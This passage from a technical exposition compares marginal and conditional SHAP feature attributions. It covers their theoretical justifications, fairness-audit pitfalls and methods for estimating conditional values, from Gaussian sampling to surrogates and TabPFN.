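There is also an argument from probability theory. A classifier estimates the probability of an outcome given all the features. Covert and colleagues ask what it should estimate given only some of them, if the answers are to obey the laws of probability and fit the distribution of the data. They prove that only the conditional average qualifies. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the conditional value function is simply

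$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

the true probability of outcome $y$ for people who share the known values. Marginal SHAP has no such interpretation when features are dependent.

Frye and colleagues checked this consequence against the early approach of training a separate model on every subset of features. Using survey data on drug consumption, they trained a random forest to predict whether someone had ever taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. It was right for 82 percent of people, compared with 57 percent for always predicting the larger group. They then trained a new forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets and used its accuracy as the value of that subset. The resulting Shapley values are the average gain in accuracy from giving a forest one more feature. The global conditional SHAP values of the original forest matched them, but the marginal values did not. Neither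 did the values from the SHAP library's branch-following method for trees, which were closer to the marginal ones even though Kumar and colleagues class that method as conditional.

Conditional SHAP can show which features are informative about an outcome without retraining the model. But it relies on the model's predictions, so its accuracy here depends on how well the model has learned the data. If a random forest fails to learn a pattern, its conditional SHAP values won't reflect that pattern.

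### Credit for features the model ignores

Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues show this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is always equal to $x_1$. Suppose both are 1:

| Known features | Conditional $v(S)$ | Marginal $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
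| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

Learning $x_2$ first reveals $x_1$ and raises the expected output by 0.5, while learning it second adds nothing. The conditional SHAP value of $x_2$ is therefore 0.25, the same as that of $x_1$, whereas marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. An unused feature can also receive credit without being an exact copy. In Rozenfeld's formula, a feature with a coefficient of zero still receives its own value times the other feature's coefficient times $\rho/2$.

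The dummy axiom still holds because it constrains only the value function, but Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people want the axioms to hold for the model. Suppose a lender follows a fairness rule that forbids using some feature. Conditional SHAP may still give that feature a large attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

In another of their examples, conditional SHAP values give the wrong direction if read as a feature's effect on the model. The model is $100x + y$, and only the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur, each with probability 1/3. Raising $y$ always raises the output, yet the conditional SHAP value of $y$ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). This is because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, when the output is high, whereas $y = 1$ can also occur with $x = 0$, when the output is low. The values are still correct as a measure of the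 information $y$ gives about the output.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried conditional SHAP on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model predicted the progression of the disease using only three of ten measurements, but the other seven also received credit. They calculated the conditional averages from exact matches in the data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, the average for every coalition except the empty one covers only that patient, so all ten features receive equal shares whatever the model is. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would produce equal shares for every patient. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but the SHAP values then depend on how similar the patients must be. Better estimation methods can reduce this problem, but they cannot remove the credit for unused features because that credit is correct under the conditional definition.

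As an alternative, Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with their values in one chosen reference case. They prove that it is the only method with a certain set of properties defined on the model itself. One of these properties is that features the model doesn't use get zero credit. Averaging Baseline Shapley over randomly chosen reference cases gives marginal SHAP, which inherits several of the properties, including this one.

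### Intervening on the program's inputs

Janzing and colleagues go further and argue that conditional expectations are the wrong way to drop a feature. Their argument begins with a standard distinction in the study of causality. Suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all influence $Y$ and a hidden common cause makes the three correlated. If we observe that $X_1$ has the value $x_1$, we also learn something about $X_2$ and $X_3$, so our expectation of $Y$ changes partly because of them. If we instead set $X_1$ to $x_1$ ourselves, the other two keep their ordinary distribution:

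$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int E[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\, p(x_2, x_3)\, dx_2\, dx_3.$$

Judea Pearl's notation $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that someone sets. Because the integral uses $p(x_2, x_3)$ rather than $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$, it removes the dependence between $X_1$ and the other two features but keeps the dependence between $X_2$ and $X_3$.

Real features often influence each other, so setting one could change the others. Janzing and colleagues therefore separate the true features, $\tilde X_j$, from the program's inputs, $X_j$, which normally copy them. The inputs don't influence each other, and they alone determine $Y$, which is the program's output and not an event in the world.

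Now suppose we overwrite the inputs in a coalition $S$ with the values $x_S$. This cuts the link between those inputs and the true features they normally copy. The other inputs still copy their true features, which have not changed, so they keep their ordinary joint distribution. The expected output is therefore

$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is exactly the marginal value function. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's software computed the right quantity by approximating the wrong one, and that attempts to improve the approximation, such as that of Aas and colleagues, are misguided.

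The derivation is valid, but the conclusion follows only if an explanation should describe what happens when someone overwrites inputs. Defenders of conditional SHAP instead want to know how the prediction would change as one learned more about a real case. Learning more about a case involves no intervention, so the equation does not apply to their question.

The experiments in the same paper do not settle the matter either. Janzing and colleagues used linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and treated $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ as each feature's true contribution. Marginal SHAP came much closer to this value than conditional SHAP did. But for a linear model this expression is the marginal SHAP value, so marginal SHAP was bound to match it except for estimation error.

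Rozenfeld extends the causal criticism. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, one can argue that $x_1$ should always join first, which gives values of 1.05 and −1.3 in the shared example. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ joins first and the values are 1.65 and −1.9. The conditional SHAP values, 1.35 and −1.6, are the averages of these. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions at once, and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. The arithmetic is right, but the objection applies only to people who give the values a causal meaning. Features can be informative about each other without affecting each other, as the readings of two thermometers are.

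Rozenfeld considers the problems of marginal SHAP practical ones, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, which better models could partly fix. This is plausible when features are moderately correlated, but not when they are exact copies, like the two sensors.

### Adding a copy of a feature

Another problem with conditional SHAP is that a feature's value can depend on whether features the model doesn't use count as players. This explains why Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional values are not additive across models. In their example, $y$ receives 22.5 for the model $y^2$, nothing for the model $x$, and only 13.25 for their sum, but they treat the first two models as having one feature each and the sum as having two. If both features are players throughout, $y$ receives 11.25 instead of 22.5 for $y^2$, and 2 instead of nothing for $x$. These add up to 13.25, so the additivity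 axiom holds.

Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general. Let a model have features $A$ and $B$, and let $C$ be an exact copy of $B$. Write $\Delta(A, S)$ for the marginal contribution of $A$ to coalition $S$. Without the copy, $A$'s share is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac12\,\Delta(A, \{B\}).$$

With the copy, $A$ arrives before both $B$ and $C$ in only a third of the orders. In the rest, at least one of them is already there, and one is as informative as both. The share becomes

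$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\,\Delta(A, \emptyset) + \tfrac23\,\Delta(A, \{B\}).$$

For the model $f = A \cdot B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent with mean 0, the average prediction is 0 and the prediction at (1, 1) is 1. If only $A$ is known, the expected output is $1 \times E[B] = 0$, and the same holds if only $B$ is known. The expected output rises to 1 only when both are known, so SHAP gives each feature 1/2.

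Now count $C$ as a player. $A$ adds nothing if it joins first and 1 if it joins after $B$, $C$ or both, so its share is 2/3. $B$ adds 1 only if it joins after $A$ and before $C$, which happens in one of the six orders. $B$ and $C$ therefore receive 1/6 each:

| Players | Share of $A$ | Share of $B$ | Share of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| $A$, $B$, $C$ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

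The model and its prediction have not changed, but $B$ and its copy $C$ now receive 1/3 in total, whereas $B$ alone used to receive 1/2. With more copies of $B$, $A$'s share would approach 1. The effect depends on the interaction between $A$ and $B$. For the model $A + B$, $A$ adds the same amount whenever it joins, so its share would stay the same, and $B$ and its copies would split $B$'s original share.

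Marginal SHAP does not have this problem if the model doesn't use the copy, because adding an unused feature to a coalition doesn't change the coalition's value. If the model uses both $B$ and $C$, marginal SHAP has the same problem as with the two sensors, and its attributions depend on how training happened to split the model's reliance between them.

Kumar and colleagues point out that this can change the result of a fairness audit. Suppose $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. Two auditors examining the same model would report different shares for $B$ if only one of them counted $C$ as a separate feature. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22 because the marginal version requires unrealistic inputs and the conditional version requires a model of how the features relate and a decision about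 which ones to count.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because its credit follows the correlations among the features. They support their argument with three examples, all using linear models or logistic regression.

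One example from Chen and colleagues uses data on 25,535 participants in NHANES, a US health survey. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict who would die within five years. Marginal SHAP gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. When they included it as a fifth feature in the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may use correlated features as substitutes for a sensitive one that its developers removed. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find these substitutes.

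The second example favours marginal SHAP. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. Marginal SHAP is therefore more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision from this model, since changing a feature the model doesn't use won't change its prediction.

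But the test favours marginal SHAP by design. The log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the others, which may be unrealistic for related features such as income and debt.

The third example used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops a gene that affects the response and keeps one that doesn't, marginal SHAP gives the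 dropped gene no credit, while conditional SHAP gives credit to both. Both methods ranked the genes better than chance, but at every cutoff conditional SHAP's top-ranked genes included more of the 40.

Switching from Lasso to Elastic Net largely removed conditional SHAP's advantage. Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Marginal SHAP found more of the 40 genes with Elastic Net than with Lasso, and did about as well as conditional SHAP with Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For linear models, a researcher may do better to choose a model that spreads weight across correlated features than to calculate conditional SHAP values. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this works for other models.

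The phrase "true to the data" can mislead as a description of conditional SHAP. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object that conditional SHAP averages the model's own outputs and so reflects both the model and the data. It also doesn't reveal causes. *FADO* notes that both versions of SHAP explain the fitted model and do not identify the process that generated the data. Conditional SHAP did well in the gene experiment because it spreads credit over a correlated group, so a ranking is less likely to miss the responsible gene, but the other genes in the group also get credit.

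Researchers still disagree about whether marginal or conditional Shapley values should be the standard. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, argues that marginal values lead to misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent, and that they remain in use because they are simpler to compute and have convenient software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* also develops a conditional method, but describes the choice as unsettled and says the two versions answer different questions.

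The evidence favours this second view. Marginal SHAP is the natural choice for identifying which inputs a program responds to, provided that its behaviour on unrealistic inputs is of interest or at least harmless. Conditional SHAP is better suited to identifying which facts about a case are informative about the prediction. Fairness audits are difficult because they often need both. A model can infer sex from other features even when the marginal value for sex is zero, as the census experiment showed. The conditional value for sex can also be nonzero when the model doesn't use it. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to report their value function along with the results. Readers need it to know what the SHAP values measure.

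### Attempts to combine the two

Michiels and colleagues propose splitting each conditional SHAP value into two parts, so that users need not choose. They illustrate this with a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores a correlated feature $x_2$, and apply the same mathematics to two settings. In a court, $x_1$ might be a previous conviction and $x_2$ the defendant's race, and the defendant would want to know that the model does not use race. In a hospital, $x_1$ might be a high heart rate and $x_2$ obesity, and a patient might want to know that obesity is relevant to the predicted risk of a heart attack.

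When a feature joins a coalition, the split divides the change in expected output into a direct part and a dependent part. The direct part is the change from entering the feature's value into the model while keeping the distribution of the remaining unknown features fixed. The dependent part is the further change from updating that distribution to reflect the new value. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) had introduced such a split for a method that requires a causal graph, and noted that marginal SHAP values contain only direct effects. The version by Michiels and colleagues does not need a graph.

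In the shared example, if $x_1$ joins first, entering 0.5 adds 0.75 directly, and raising the expected $x_2$ from 0 to 0.3 adds another 0.3. If $x_1$ joins second, its expected value is already −0.6, so entering 0.5 adds 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 directly, and there is nothing left to update. Averaging over both orders, and doing the same for $x_2$, gives:

| Feature | Direct part | Dependent part | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP |
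|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | −1.15 | −0.45 | −1.6 | −1 |

A feature that the model ignores always has a direct part of zero, as the defendant wants. But the direct parts are not the marginal SHAP values, and they do not satisfy efficiency on their own. Here they sum to 0.05, while efficiency requires −0.25.

The split also brings back some unrealistic inputs, because the direct part combines a feature's newly known value with values of the unknown features that were drawn without using it. For the model $10x_1 - 9x_2$ with identical sensors, each feature has a conditional value of 0.5. For $x_1$ this splits into a direct part of 5 and a dependent part of −4.5, and for $x_2$ into a direct part of −4.5 and a dependent part of 5. The split shows that the model differs from one that simply returns $x_1$, but only by using inputs on which the sensors disagree.

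Michiels and colleagues repeated the loan test with house prices, imagining a mayor who changes features of a town to raise its predicted prices. With a linear model and 200 towns, each ranking did best on the test that matched its own formula. The marginal ranking worked best when they set each feature to its overall average, and the direct parts worked best when they set it to its expected value given the features not yet changed. They acknowledge that their method, like conditional SHAP, needs the conditional distributions, and that experts in other fields may not care about the distinction between the two parts.

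*RelShap* combines the versions differently, using only dependencies that are known exactly. If $x_2$ is a function of $x_1$, knowing $x_1$ also fixes $x_2$, which prevents contradictions. When only $x_2$ is known, the method draws $x_1$ marginally, so the two values may still contradict each other. For a linear model, *RelShap* moves half of the marginal credit for the derived feature $x_2$ to $x_1$.

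Another option is to treat a group of dependent features as one player. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional versions give each group the same value. Grouping also solves the problem of copies. In the example $f = A \cdot B$, $B$ and $C$ would form a single player and $A$'s share would return to 1/2. However, the explanation becomes less detailed. In the shared example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would form a single group that receives the whole value of −0.25, and neither feature would have a value of its own.

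## Estimating conditional SHAP values

In the two-feature example, we knew that both features were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, so we could calculate the expected value of one from the other. With real data, we first have to estimate such relations for every coalition.

### One distribution per coalition

A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions. Each one except the empty and full coalitions needs its own conditional distribution, so ten features require 1,022 distributions and fourteen require 16,382.

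The most direct method averages the model's output over the rows of data that match the known values exactly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) notes that this average approaches the right answer as the number of matches grows, but matches quickly become scarce as more values are known. Suppose a dataset of 30,000 people has fourteen yes/no features, all independent and evenly split. If thirteen are known, fewer than four people match on average. With continuous features, there is usually no match at all. Frye and colleagues could use exact matches for their drug survey only because its ten features were all binary.

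Sampling the coalitions reduces the work, but each sampled coalition still needs a conditional estimate. Kernel SHAP weights each sampled coalition by how often it was drawn, which adds random variation. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) replaces these counts with fixed weights, which achieved the same accuracy as the SHAP library with 5 to 50 percent fewer coalitions.

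One way to get the estimate is to draw plausible values for the missing features, run the model on the completed cases and average the outputs. The other is to train a regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone.

### Gaussian, copula and empirical sampling

Aas and colleagues proposed several ways of drawing the missing values, all of which need only the training data and the instance. The simplest assumes that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. One estimates its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training data. For any coalition $S$, the missing features then also follow a normal distribution, with mean and covariance

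$$\mu_{\bar S} + B(x_S - \mu_S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

The subscripts mark the parts of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the known features $S$ and the missing features $\bar S$. The matrix $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients of a linear regression of the missing features on the known ones. In the two-feature example, $B$ is the correlation, 0.6, so knowing $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ with a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The method needs little computation because it uses the same estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for all coalitions. It fails when the features are far from normal. For instance, it can draw a negative income, and it treats every relation between features as linear. It also cannot directly handle categories such as occupation.

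The Gaussian copula method relaxes part of the assumption. A copula describes how features depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale by its rank, so that the median becomes 0 and a value at the 97.5th percentile becomes about 1.96.
2. Draw the missing features on this scale with the Gaussian formulas.
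3. Convert the draws back to the original scale by the same ranks.

With a Gaussian copula, every drawn value lies within the range seen in the data, however skewed the feature is. But the features' dependence must still be Gaussian after they are transformed to the normal scale. If two features move together only when both are low, as two share prices might in a crash, the copula spreads that dependence over the whole range. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) uses vine copulas for this reason, because they build the joint distribution out of many two-feature copulas, which can take more flexible shapes.

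The empirical method assumes no particular distribution. It measures how far each training row is from the instance, using only the known features and allowing for their scales and correlations. A row at distance $D$ receives the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The method then pastes each row's values for the missing features into the instance, as marginal SHAP does, and takes a weighted average of the model's outputs. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how similar a row must be to the instance to receive much weight. If $\sigma$ is small, the average depends on a few rows and is noisy. If it is very large, all rows count equally and the result is marginal SHAP. The completed cases still combine values from two rows, but those rows are similar in the known features.

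This breaks down as more features become known, because no row is close to the instance in many respects at once. Aas and colleagues found that the empirical method worked well with up to about three known features and that the Gaussian and copula methods did better beyond that. They therefore combined them. In a simulation with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a boosted-tree model, they could calculate the true conditional SHAP values and compare:

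| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling (Kernel SHAP) | 1.18 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.53 |
| Gaussian | 0.38 |
| Empirical | 0.31 |
| Empirical up to three known features, then Gaussian | 0.20 |

Even the plain Gaussian method removed about two-thirds of the error, although its assumption was wrong here. The choice of method can also reverse an explanation. For one customer in a dataset on mortgage defaults, one group of features raised the predicted risk the most in the combined method's results but lowered it the most in Kernel SHAP's. The true values for that customer are unknown, so the example shows only how much the methods' results can differ.

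Olsen and colleagues ran a broader simulation with eight features. Methods that assumed the correct distribution were the most accurate in most settings. When the features were skewed rather than normally distributed, the Gaussian method was no longer the most accurate. Marginal sampling was often the worst under strong dependence, but it did relatively better when the training set had only 100 rows, too few to learn the dependence well.

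The R package shapr implements the Gaussian, copula and empirical methods. It also offers conditional inference trees, which split the training rows into groups by their known features and draw the missing values from the instance's group. These trees can handle categorical features, but each coalition needs its own tree. Users can choose one method for all coalitions or a different one for each number of known features, as in the combined approach.

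### A generative model that fills in features

Frye and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for complex data such as images. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each case into a few hidden numbers and a decoder reconstructs the case from them. They added a third network, the masked encoder, which estimates the hidden numbers from the known features alone. To fill in the missing features, they draw hidden numbers from the masked encoder and pass them to the decoder.

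All three networks train together on complete cases with some features hidden. The main part of the objective, which training maximises, is

$$E_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid x_S)\bigr),$$

where $z$ stands for the hidden numbers, $q$ for the encoder, $p$ for the decoder and $r$ for the masked encoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the masked encoder for guessing differently from the encoder, which has seen the whole case.

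One trained autoencoder covers every coalition, and it does not depend on the model being explained, so researchers can reuse it for any model built on the same data. But because its training does not account for which features matter to that model, it may use capacity on details that don't affect the predictions and get an important relationship between features slightly wrong. The decoder in this design also samples each feature separately once the latent variables are fixed, so it loses any dependence they do not capture.

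### A surrogate that predicts the value function

The second method from Frye and colleagues does not fill in anything. It trains a surrogate, another neural network, to predict the output of the original model from incomplete cases. For each training case, one runs the original model on the full case and records $f(x)$. One then picks a random coalition, replaces the features outside it with a marker value that never occurs in the data (they used −1), and trains the surrogate $g$ to minimise

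$$E\bigl[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\bigr].$$

Many different cases share the same known values, and the surrogate cannot tell them apart. The single guess with the smallest squared error for all of them is their average output, which is exactly the conditional value function. The original model runs only on real cases, so its behaviour on unrealistic inputs never enters the calculation. (WeightedSHAP, a later method that reweights the coalitions, also uses a surrogate.)

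Each model needs its own surrogate, a single network that has to learn what may be thousands of different averages. The surrogate can then estimate each average without random draws. Frye and colleagues needed about a tenth as many model evaluations with the surrogate as with the autoencoder to reach the same precision, and the results varied less between training runs.

The same training error can serve to compare estimators on real data, where nobody knows the true SHAP values. For any estimate $\hat v$ of the conditional value function $v$,

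$$E\bigl[(v - \hat v)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(f - \hat v)^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(f - v)^2\bigr].$$

One can measure the first term on the right with held-out cases and use it as a score. The last term reflects how much the output varies among cases that share the known values. It is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means a better estimate. But the last term is usually unknown, so the score can be used to rank estimators but not to tell how close the best one is to the truth. The score also measures errors in the value function, which may cancel or add up in the SHAP values. Olsen and colleagues compared errors in the value function with errors in the SHAP values in simulations where they could check both, and found that the two gave very similar rankings.

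The drug survey is an exception, because exact matches give the lowest achievable score, 0.0436. Marginal sampling scored 0.0634, the autoencoder 0.0536 and the surrogate 0.0441. The autoencoder removed about half of the avoidable error, and the surrogate removed nearly all of it. The surrogate also scored best on the abalone, census and handwritten-digit data.

Later tests were less favourable. Olsen and colleagues trained a surrogate of the same design on the census data, this time to explain a boosted-tree model, and it scored 0.085, about twice the 0.041 of marginal sampling. Their improved version scored 0.045, still slightly worse than marginal sampling, whereas an autoencoder scored 0.027. The continuous features in these data are almost uncorrelated, so ignoring their dependence adds little error to marginal sampling. A poorly fitted surrogate can estimate conditional values less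 accurately than a method that ignores dependence.

Olsen and colleagues also tried surrogates other than neural networks, but these required listing every coalition for every training case in advance. For the census data, that was 30,000 × 16,382, or about 491 million rows, and the computer ran out of memory. The alternative is to train a separate regression for each coalition. This was among the most accurate approaches on their real datasets, especially when the regression had the same form as the model being explained, such as a random forest for a random forest. But it was extremely slow, taking 35 days of processor time on the census data with boosted trees and 98 days with random forests.

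Most of that time goes into training, after which each explanation takes very little time. In one simulation, the Gaussian method called the model almost 16 million times to explain 250 predictions and took about nine seconds for each. Regressions that were already trained explained all 250 in half a second. Regression is therefore a good choice for a company that explains every decision of one fixed model, but sampling works better for a researcher who compares many models on the same data.

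### Tabular foundation models

A foundation model for tables can, in effect, replace thousands of separate regressions without further training. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. Given a table of examples with known answers, it predicts the answers for new rows in a single pass. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, published in February 2026, uses it to estimate the value function. For each coalition, the method gives TabPFN only the columns of the known features, with the original model's outputs as the answers.

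The paper reuses the datasets and models of Olsen and colleagues, with the abalone data in two versions. The table gives the score of marginal sampling, of the best earlier estimator and of the best version of TabPFN, where lower is better:

| Data | Coalitions | Model explained | Marginal | Best earlier estimator | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 128 | smooth | 8.679 | 1.169 (2 minutes) | 1.135 (2 minutes) |
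| Abalone, 8 features | 256 | smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 (12 hours) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
| Diabetes | 1,024 | linear | 0.196 | 0.126 (2 seconds) | 0.125 (12 minutes) |
| Red wine | 2,048 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 (9 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |
| Census | 16,384 | boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026 (35 days) | 0.029 (11 hours) |

TabPFN was the most accurate method for the three smooth models, although a plain linear regression did practically as well on the diabetes data and took two seconds. On the census data, TabPFN was nearly as accurate as the best method and took a small fraction of the time. The times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier methods ran on CPUs.

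The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it is not the best itself. That is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where its best score was 0.129, against 0.071 for the best method. Several versions of TabPFN scored between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as marginal sampling. The output of a random forest jumps at thresholds, and a second random forest can reproduce those jumps better than a network that tends to fit smooth functions. This is a serious limitation because random forests and boosted trees are among the models people most often explain with SHAP.

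TabPFN can also act as a surrogate, using one table for all coalitions and marking unknown features as missing. This worked badly when only the new rows had missing values, probably because few of the synthetic datasets TabPFN was trained on had entire columns missing. Its errors on the diabetes, wine and census data could then exceed those of marginal sampling. Also hiding features in the example rows helped considerably, but the version in the paper accepts only 50,000 rows, or about three for each of the 16,382 coalitions in the census data.

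### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

For models made of decision trees, the SHAP library has path-dependent TreeSHAP, a much faster method that needs neither background data nor a second model. It sends the instance down each tree, following the branch that fits the instance when a split uses a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way.

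These counts reflect some of the dependence between features, because those at each split include only cases that passed the splits above it. But they are not conditional on known features that the tree has not yet split on.

Suppose two features take the values 0 and 1, and a tree returns $x_1 + x_2$. Of 100 training cases, 40 have both features at 0, 40 have both at 1, and 10 have each of the mixed combinations. The tree splits on $x_1$ first and then on $x_2$. For the instance (1, 1), the three methods give:

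| Known features | Conditional | Marginal | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| $x_2$ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP values** | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.65, 0.35) |

If only $x_1$ is known, the method follows the branch for $x_1 = 1$, where 40 of the 50 training cases have $x_2 = 1$. This gives the conditional value of 1.8. If only $x_2$ is known, the method weights the two branches of the first split equally, because each received 50 training cases. It therefore does not account for the fact that $x_1$ is probably 1 as well, and returns the marginal value of 1.5. The two features play identical roles in the data and the predictions, yet $x_1$ receives almost twice as much credit because the tree splits on it first. A tree that split on $x_2$ first would make the same predictions, but the two features' SHAP values would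 be swapped.

The same preference for early splits appeared in the drug survey, where the method's values were roughly similar to the marginal ones, but it assigned more credit to the most predictive drug and somewhat less to the others. Frye and colleagues explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first. The method is meant to estimate conditional SHAP values, and Olsen and Jullum list it among the shortcuts for doing so. But in the simulation by Aas and colleagues with ten skewed features, its mean error as an estimate of those values was 1.181, almost the same as the 1.182 for marginal sampling.

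According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default for tree models since version 0.47 has been "auto", which uses marginal sampling if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. The library can explain probabilities instead of log-odds only with marginal sampling. Neither method estimates conditional values the way shapr does.

### Confidence intervals

All of these methods return estimates without a margin of error. Two papers from 2026 provide confidence intervals for a feature's overall importance across the data, but not for the SHAP values of a single prediction.

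*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* uses the conditional value function. It measures how well a coalition predicts the model's output by

$$V(S) = -E\bigl[(f(X) - v(S; X))^2\bigr]$$

and divides the total improvement among the features with the Shapley formula. A feature's importance is zero only if it never improves the prediction, whatever else is known. The procedure fits a copula to one part of the data and calculates importances on the rest, so that the same cases do not serve both purposes. It also splits the random draws into two independent halves, because squaring the error of a single noisy average would overstate it.

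The theory guarantees that a 95 percent interval contains the true importance about 95 percent of the time in large samples, if the features are continuous and the estimated copula approaches the true one fast enough. With 500 cases and independent normal features, the intervals contained the true importance in 91 to 96 percent of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for them fell to 73 and 68 percent, and larger samples did not fix this. When the copula had the wrong shape, coverage fell to 80 and 88 percent. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strongly correlated features, for which people most need conditional values. The paper recommends treating such features as a group.

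Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for the average absolute SHAP value and the average squared SHAP value, two common summaries of importance. They use the marginal value function. They explain the true average outcome for each combination of features instead of the output of a particular trained model, so their intervals don't measure how reliable the explanation of a deployed model is.

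Their theorem also requires real cases and pasted hybrids to overlap. Every kind of hybrid must be possible in the data, which rules out features that are exact copies or functions of others. The ratio between the density of hybrids and the density of real cases also must not vary too much. They call this condition mild, but for two normally distributed features it already fails at a correlation of 0.5, so it would exclude the two-feature example, where the correlation is 0.6.

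### One error for another

Conditional SHAP avoids errors caused by the model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, but it requires estimating a second model, which can also be wrong.

The example of the two perfect sensors shows how favourable this exchange can be. For the model $10x_1 - 9x_2$ at (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives (10, −9) and conditional SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5). If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a Gaussian estimator puts their correlation at 0.99 instead of 1, the estimated conditional values are about (0.6, 0.4). Even a poor estimate of 0.9 gives (1.45, −0.45), which is misleading but much closer to the true conditional values than the marginal values are.

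When features are nearly independent, there is less to gain from a second model, and it may do more harm than good, as the surrogates did on the census data. An analyst can't detect bad estimates from the SHAP values alone. Every estimator uses the same average prediction and the same full prediction, so its SHAP values satisfy efficiency even if its estimates for predictions with only some features known are bad. In the two-feature example, using a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.6 would change the SHAP values from (1.35, −1.6) to (0.95, −1.2), but both pairs add up to −0.25.

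Scoring estimators on held-out cases can reveal such an error. Users can score marginal sampling the same way to check whether their conditional estimator is at least better than ignoring the dependence between features.

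## Keeping marginal SHAP closer to the data

Several methods try to keep the main advantage of marginal SHAP, which is that unused features get zero credit, while also using realistic inputs, the main advantage of conditional SHAP. Most of them restrict which values marginal SHAP can combine.

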